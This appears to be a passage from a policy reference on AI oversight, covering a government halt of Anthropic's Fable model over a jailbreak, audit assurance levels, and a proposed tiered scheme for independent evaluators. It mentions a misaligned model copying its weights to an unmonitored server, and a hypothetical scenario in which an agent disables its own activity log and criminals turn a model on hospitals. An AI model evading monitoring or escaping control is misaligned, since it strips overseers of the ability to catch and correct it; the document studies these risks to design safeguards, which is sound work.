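The government and Anthropic disagreed about the evidence. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's case as put by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic described the flaws as minor and already known. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the one piece of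 attack code in Amazon's report.

The letter did not settle the matter, because it gave no details of the security concern. It mainly cited a rule about military intelligence, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026).

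The order also wasn't based on an independent evaluation. Before the launch, the AI Security Institute, the US government and several private organisations had helped Anthropic's own teams attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours. But the finding that led to the halt came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and sells AI models of its own. Amazon may well have been right to report it, but an independent team should have checked the finding before the government acted, or within a few days of the order.

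Anthropic had no clear way to appeal. Export control decisions are largely exempt from the usual court review of federal agencies, although a company can still argue that an agency has exceeded its powers. The Harvard Law Review essay gives grounds for that argument. Under existing rules, an export to a foreigner inside the United States occurs only if there is a "release" of technology, and someone who sends Fable a question never sees its code or its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June.

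Anthropic negotiated instead, and trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also rejects harmless requests more often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. If the halt was a mistake, Anthropic and its customers bore the losses, since American law generally protects the government from claims over decisions of this kind.

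The government could act within hours because it didn't have to publish its reasons or show anyone its evidence first. An emergency power needs that speed, but the order could lapse after two weeks unless the regulator published its reasons and an independent test confirmed the danger. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to write standards and a procedure if the government is going to switch models on and off.

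Governments can also halt a release by asking. Later in June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI complied, and officials approved access customer by customer, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026). OpenAI objected to making this the norm, arguing that it keeps useful tools from people who defend computer systems. OpenAI had no formal order to appeal, and refusing would have looked risky after what had happened to Anthropic.

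Other authorities have narrower powers. Italy's data protection regulator blocked ChatGPT over privacy for about a month in 2023. China's internet regulator can suspend public chatbots that break its rules. Britain's AI Security Institute can't order a halt. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model over a catastrophic risk, but it is still a bill.

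### Models used only inside the company

Most of these powers are designed for models that are products. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that models a company never releases may still fall under the EU's AI Act. But the Commission can't recall a model that nobody has bought. Its power to order a developer to reduce a risk fits internal use better, though the Commission hasn't yet used it on a model that runs only on American servers. The order against Anthropic did apply to internal use, which it barred for foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that such a ban could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

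Internal use may also require a faster response. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a powerful misaligned model could cause a loss of control before release, for example by copying its weights to a server that nobody monitors. Talks with a regulator would take far too long to prevent that.

A halt inside the company is also much less disruptive, so it should require weaker evidence. The developer can take away an agent's internet access or go back to an older model for a day, and customers won't notice. An embedded evaluator could have the right to call a named employee, who must suspend an agent at once if it does something on an agreed list, such as disabling its own monitoring. The board committee would hear about it within a day. If the alarm was false, the company would have lost some hours of research, a small enough loss that it wouldn't need an appeal.

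### Models already released

Withdrawing a released model hurts people who have come to rely on it. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable. The case for a halt is also easier to check after release, because it can be based on real incidents instead of guesses about what users might do.

A regulator should therefore try narrower measures first unless the danger is immediate. Such measures ended the dispute over Fable. Anthropic blocked one technique and sent the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, while selected organisations regained access to Mythos before others did. If the government had ordered those steps on 12 June, most customers could have kept their access.

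No one can fully halt a deployment once the model's weights are available for anyone to download. Anthropic could switch off Fable within hours because it runs on computers the company controls or rents. The developer of a downloadable model can take down its own copy but can't reach the copies on other people's machines. Anyone with the power to halt such a model has to use it before the release, so the threshold for an open release should be stricter, and the tests longer, than for a model the developer can still switch off.

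## How could independence be graded for frontier models?

AI developers have no equivalent of the table that functional safety engineers use to look up how independent an assessor must be. The White House accord calls for independent assessments without defining independence or who qualifies as an assessor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could meet this commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and could gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave this gap.

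The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would grade oversight by company size. The audit and the stricter review would apply only to developers that exceed both a revenue threshold and a spending threshold, so an independent laboratory that sold nothing would face neither, however dangerous its models. Some developers don't prioritise releasing products, and Brundage and colleagues give Safe Superintelligence as an example.

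### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues proposed a different scale in January 2026, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that grade how much confidence an audit can give. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), their paper came out with the launch of AVERI, an institute that promotes audits of frontier developers.

| Level | Can detect | Can't detect | Who audits, and on what terms | Estimated cost |
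|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; concealment | One organisation or a small team, which discloses its conflicts | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; skilled fraud | Accredited evaluators under a lead auditor, with cooling-off periods, several sources of income and disclosed terms | $1 million or more |
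| AAL-3 | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties | Several accredited auditors over several years, whom the developer doesn't pay | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Ways of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several independently chosen teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

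An AAL-1 audit typically takes a few weeks and relies heavily on what the company says. Auditors could correctly clear a company's best-known product and miss a riskier model that only employees use. An AAL-2 audit takes months. Auditors repeat some of the company's tests, interview staff and check that the model they examined is the one on sale. At AAL-3, they can look into anything and watch major decisions as the company makes them. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, with unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and tests that destroy sample chips to check for tampering. Brundage and colleagues think the United States and China might need this level if they ever agreed on common safety standards.

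The paper acknowledges that the cost estimates are very uncertain. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It judged AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible. Real audits may not fit neatly into one level. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic drew on internal records, like an AAL-2 audit, but didn't include tests of the unreleased models, which even an AAL-1 audit normally would.

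Starting at AAL-3, the audited company no longer pays its auditor. The first two levels rely on the company not trying to deceive its auditors. Higher levels are meant to catch deception, and a company willing to hide a training run might also use its fees to pressure the auditor. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay auditors. Under Anthropic's plan with Accenture, the largest announced so far, the developer still pays.

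### A scheme based on hazard

The assurance levels describe what an audit can establish, but not which models need which audit. The scheme below is original to this reference, and no government or company has adopted it. It takes the idea from functional safety that independence should increase with possible harm and novelty, and combines it with the options for access, funding, conflicts of interest and halts from earlier sections.

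The worst harm a model could plausibly cause sets its starting tier. The line between the light and standard tiers can come from Illinois's new AI safety law, which counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A model that could do only less harm than this starts in the light tier. One that could cause a catastrophe starts in the standard tier, and one that could cause harm nobody could contain or reverse starts in the strict tier.

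A model moves up one tier if it is novel, meaning it is much more capable than the last model that evaluators fully assessed, works in an unfamiliar way, or has powers no earlier model had. Internal use counts as well as public release, so a model can be in the strict tier before it has customers.

| | Light | Standard | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum access | AL1 on Charnock and colleagues' scale | AL2, plus company records and interviews | AL3, plus a permanent team inside the company that may examine anything relevant |
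| Who pays | The developer, at a fixed fee | A pooled industry fund | A compulsory levy, or the pooled fund until a levy exists |
| Conflict rule | No shares in the developer; disclose other ties | Also no other business with the developer; former employees wait a year before leading | Also a two-year wait, and an outside firm reviews all conflicts |
| Power to halt | The board must follow the advice or publish its reasons | The evaluator can also delay release for ten days if the model crosses an agreed threshold | The evaluator can also have internal agents suspended at once, and a regulator decides whether a model over the threshold may be released |

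In every tier, a neutral body chooses the evaluator from an accredited list. The developer proposes the tier, but the evaluator has to confirm it. If they disagree, the stricter tier applies until an oversight body decides.

Nobody can yet do a complete AAL-3 audit, so evaluators in the strict tier would sometimes have to report that a claim on which safety depends is unsupported. The developer should then hold back any use that relies on that claim, even if this means some models can't be used at all.

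### One evaluator or several?

A single lead evaluator knows the whole case, can sign the report and takes responsibility for it. When several organisations share an audit, each may assume another has checked a difficult point. Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to coordinate specialists, and cite evidence from financial auditing that results improve when lead auditors must sign their findings.

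However, a lead evaluator's blind spots can affect the whole audit. Suppose each of two teams would miss a danger 30% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 9% of the time. If they use the same tests and assumptions, the figure will be close to 30%. A second team is therefore worth its cost mainly if it uses different methods.

Extra teams also raise more false alarms. If two teams each wrongly call a safe model dangerous 10% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, at least one will do so 19% of the time. A finding by either team should be enough to delay a release, but not to ban it.

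Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* leaves open whether verification should be done by a single organisation or a competitive market. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private verification, wants more verifiers but accepts that competition suits voluntary checks better than compulsory ones. If a neutral body assigned the work, verifiers would not compete for it by being lenient.

In the strict tier, one lead evaluator should sign the report, and the oversight body should pick a second team whose methods differ from the lead's. The second team should publish its own findings, so the lead can't leave disagreements out of a joint summary. One evaluator is enough in the other tiers, where the smaller hazard doesn't justify using more of the few available experts.

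### One model from training to an incident

Suppose that in January 2028 a developer called Calder is about to train Tern, a model that will work unsupervised for weeks at a time. Illinois's law still applies, and Congress has given a federal regulator the power to suspend models.

Calder's safety team proposes the standard tier for Tern. It accepts that Tern could help cause a catastrophic cyberattack but argues that the design resembles that of Calder's last model. The evaluator disagrees because no earlier Calder model has worked unsupervised for so long. The oversight body sides with the evaluator, puts Tern in the strict tier and appoints a second evaluation team. Before training starts, Calder and the two evaluation teams agree on the test that could delay the release. Each evaluation team will have Tern try 300 times to break into a copy of a bank's network, and a single success will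 count.

In April, Calder wants to use an unfinished version of Tern to write research code. The lead evaluator's staff inside the company first check the systems that will monitor the model. A week later, they see an agent switch off its own activity log. They call the employee on duty, who suspends every Tern agent within minutes. The board's safety committee hears about it that day. Calder loses two days of research while it repairs the monitoring.

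In the July release tests, all 300 of the lead evaluator's attempts fail. The second team fine-tunes Tern and gives it better tools, and it breaks in six times. The second team delays the release for ten days, and Calder now has to show that its safeguards are good enough. Calder adds a filter, and the second team fails to get past it in another 300 attempts. The regulator lets Calder sell Tern to vetted customers in August and to everyone in September. The lead evaluator signs a public report that expires if Calder makes a major change. Calder publishes the transparency report that Illinois requires when a developer deploys a new frontier model.

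In October, Calder gives Tern a tool for controlling other computers remotely and doesn't tell the evaluators. At 9am on a Monday in November, Calder learns that criminals have set Tern to attack a chain of hospitals with little human direction. More than 50 patients have already been seriously harmed. Because other patients' lives are at imminent risk, Illinois's law requires Calder to alert a law enforcement or public safety authority by 9am on Tuesday. It must also report the incident to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general by 9am on Thursday.

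On Monday afternoon, the regulator orders Calder to switch off the new tool for everyone but lets customers keep the rest of Tern. The order will lapse after two weeks unless the regulator publishes its reasons and an independent test confirms the danger.

The lead evaluator signed the report on Tern, so it would be judging its own work if it investigated. The oversight body therefore appoints a team that has never worked on the model. That team finds that the October change ended the report's validity, and that Calder published no new transparency report for the change. Illinois's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the penalty covers. The team also asks why the lead evaluator, which has staff inside Calder, took a month to notice the new tool. The oversight body reviews the lead evaluator's accreditation.

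### Are there enough evaluators?

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 1 January 2028. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that the law "describes a profession that does not exist". Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards, which accountants are usually qualified to do, and have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, which AI evaluators usually have.

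Money is the easier part of the problem. If a year-round audit costs $5 million, auditing all six companies that signed the White House accord would cost $30 million a year. METR alone raised more than twice that in six months. The US government would need a larger budget to do the audits itself. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts the Center for AI Standards and Innovation's budget at $15 million, enough for only three audits.

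Trained people are harder to find, especially if, as Chiodo told Krywko, an audit team has to match the development team role for role. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, including graduate students, who already have many of the technical skills. Accounting firms could take on governance and record-keeping, leaving specialists free to test models. Desai reports that the AICPA (the American accountants' association) and a company called AIUC recently began offering a joint service of this kind. It combines an established security audit with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter.

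The tiers would also save experts' time, because a minor update to a familiar model wouldn't need a permanent team. But if no qualified evaluator is free for a strict-tier model, the developer shouldn't go ahead without one, although the EU's code of practice can allow this. It could limit the model to uses covered by a lower tier until an evaluator is available. That would slow some releases and give developers a reason to help train more evaluators.

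### Could developers game the tier?

A developer could split a big change into ten small updates and call each one familiar. The scheme guards against this by comparing every update with the last model that evaluators fully assessed, not with the previous update. The FRONTIER Act provides similar protection by counting the computing power used for later fine-tuning as well as for the original training run.

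That bill has weaknesses, though. It would cover only models trained with more than about 10²⁶ calculations, and the Under Secretary of Commerce could raise this threshold but not lower it. As training methods improve, developers could build equally dangerous models with less computing power, and the law would not cover them. The bill would also let each developer describe its own process for deciding when a change is big enough to require disclosure, although the Under Secretary would write criteria for this.

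Spot checks would help deter developers from underrating their updates. Suppose the oversight body picked one in ten light-tier updates at random and had another evaluator review each one thoroughly. A developer that deliberately underrated ten updates in a year would have about a 65% chance of seeing at least one of them picked. But this works only for models that the oversight body knows about. Lower-level audits can't reliably find a secret training run, so the scheme would also need to protect employees who report one.

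Companies can also avoid scrutiny by keeping an audit's scope narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to have covered too little to change employers' behaviour much. Evaluators in the proposed scheme therefore need the right to widen an audit when they find something unexpected.

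### Could approval become a shield?

A developer whose model has passed an audit may use the result to avoid blame when the model causes harm. Some advocates have wanted the law to allow this. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) described proposals to give some legal immunity to companies that could prove they met safety standards, and reported that Fathom was campaigning for state certification bills. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

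Brundage and colleagues similarly object to giving companies broad immunity in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors. They think the case for protection is strongest when a user knowingly misuses a model in a way that even the best safeguards couldn't plausibly have prevented.

California's rule is better. Under SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm (GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026)). A careful developer can show the audit to a court, and the injured person can still argue that the developer ignored a known danger. The July tests would be of little help to Calder because the attack used a tool that Calder added in October.

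IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act included a liability shield for verifiers. Brundage and colleagues fear that without some protection, auditors might refuse the riskiest work, since one lawsuit could cost far more than the fee. But if the law protected both the evaluator and the developer, nobody would have to compensate the victims. It would be safer to protect evaluators that follow accepted methods in good faith and keep the developer fully liable.

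No legal rule can stop customers from reading too much into a favourable report. The evaluator should therefore state on the first page what it didn't examine and when its findings expire.

### Who should oversee the evaluators?

Several states have started to regulate evaluators, and California has gone furthest. The Office of Sen. McNerney describes the state's SB 813 as a voluntary framework, and developers don't have to hire the "independent verification organisations" it covers. A state agency must set criteria for designating these organisations, and procedures for suspending them, by the start of 2028. The organisations may charge the companies they assess market-rate fees, as long as payment doesn't depend on the result.

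A second California law, AB 1405, is compulsory for auditors. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 nobody may sell or carry out an audit of compliance with the state's AI laws without joining a public register. Anyone will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version also banned them from taking such a job for a year afterwards, but legislators dropped that ban, so an auditor could join the company as soon as the audit was finished. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026) reports that Virginia is studying a licensing system and that its legislators could consider a bill in early 2027.

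A register identifies the auditors publicly and a licence shows that they once met certain requirements, but neither shows whether a particular audit was any good. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to checking audit quality, because a verifier would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete or it failed to follow its submitted plan.

Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal. The PCAOB is a nonprofit that sets standards for the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can punish them, though the government has the final say over its standards. An AI version could pay staff more than a government agency can, which would help it hire people who might otherwise join a developer. To resist capture, it would have several sources of funding and many board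 members from outside the AI and auditing industries, perhaps including some appointed by foreign governments.

The body's most useful power would be to have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. If two competent teams often reached different conclusions from the same evidence, the public would learn how much to trust either. But repeating every audit would double the demand for experts, so the body should have only a random sample repeated, mostly from the strict tier.

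The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. If it also inspected their audits, it would be judging its own choices of auditor. Having a fund assign the work and a separate body inspect it would avoid this conflict but make the system more complicated and expensive.

The United States would need a law to create an inspectorate. Until then, donors and insurers could pay for public reviews of existing audits, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. These reviews could check whether each report gives enough detail for someone with the same access to repeat the work.

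Even a strong inspectorate would at first find it hard to ban an evaluator, its harshest penalty. If there were only four qualified evaluators, banning one would remove a quarter of the supply, and everyone would know the inspectorate was reluctant. It would therefore need smaller penalties that it could use often, such as fining an evaluator, charging it for a repeat audit, or barring the person who signed a careless report from leading another audit.
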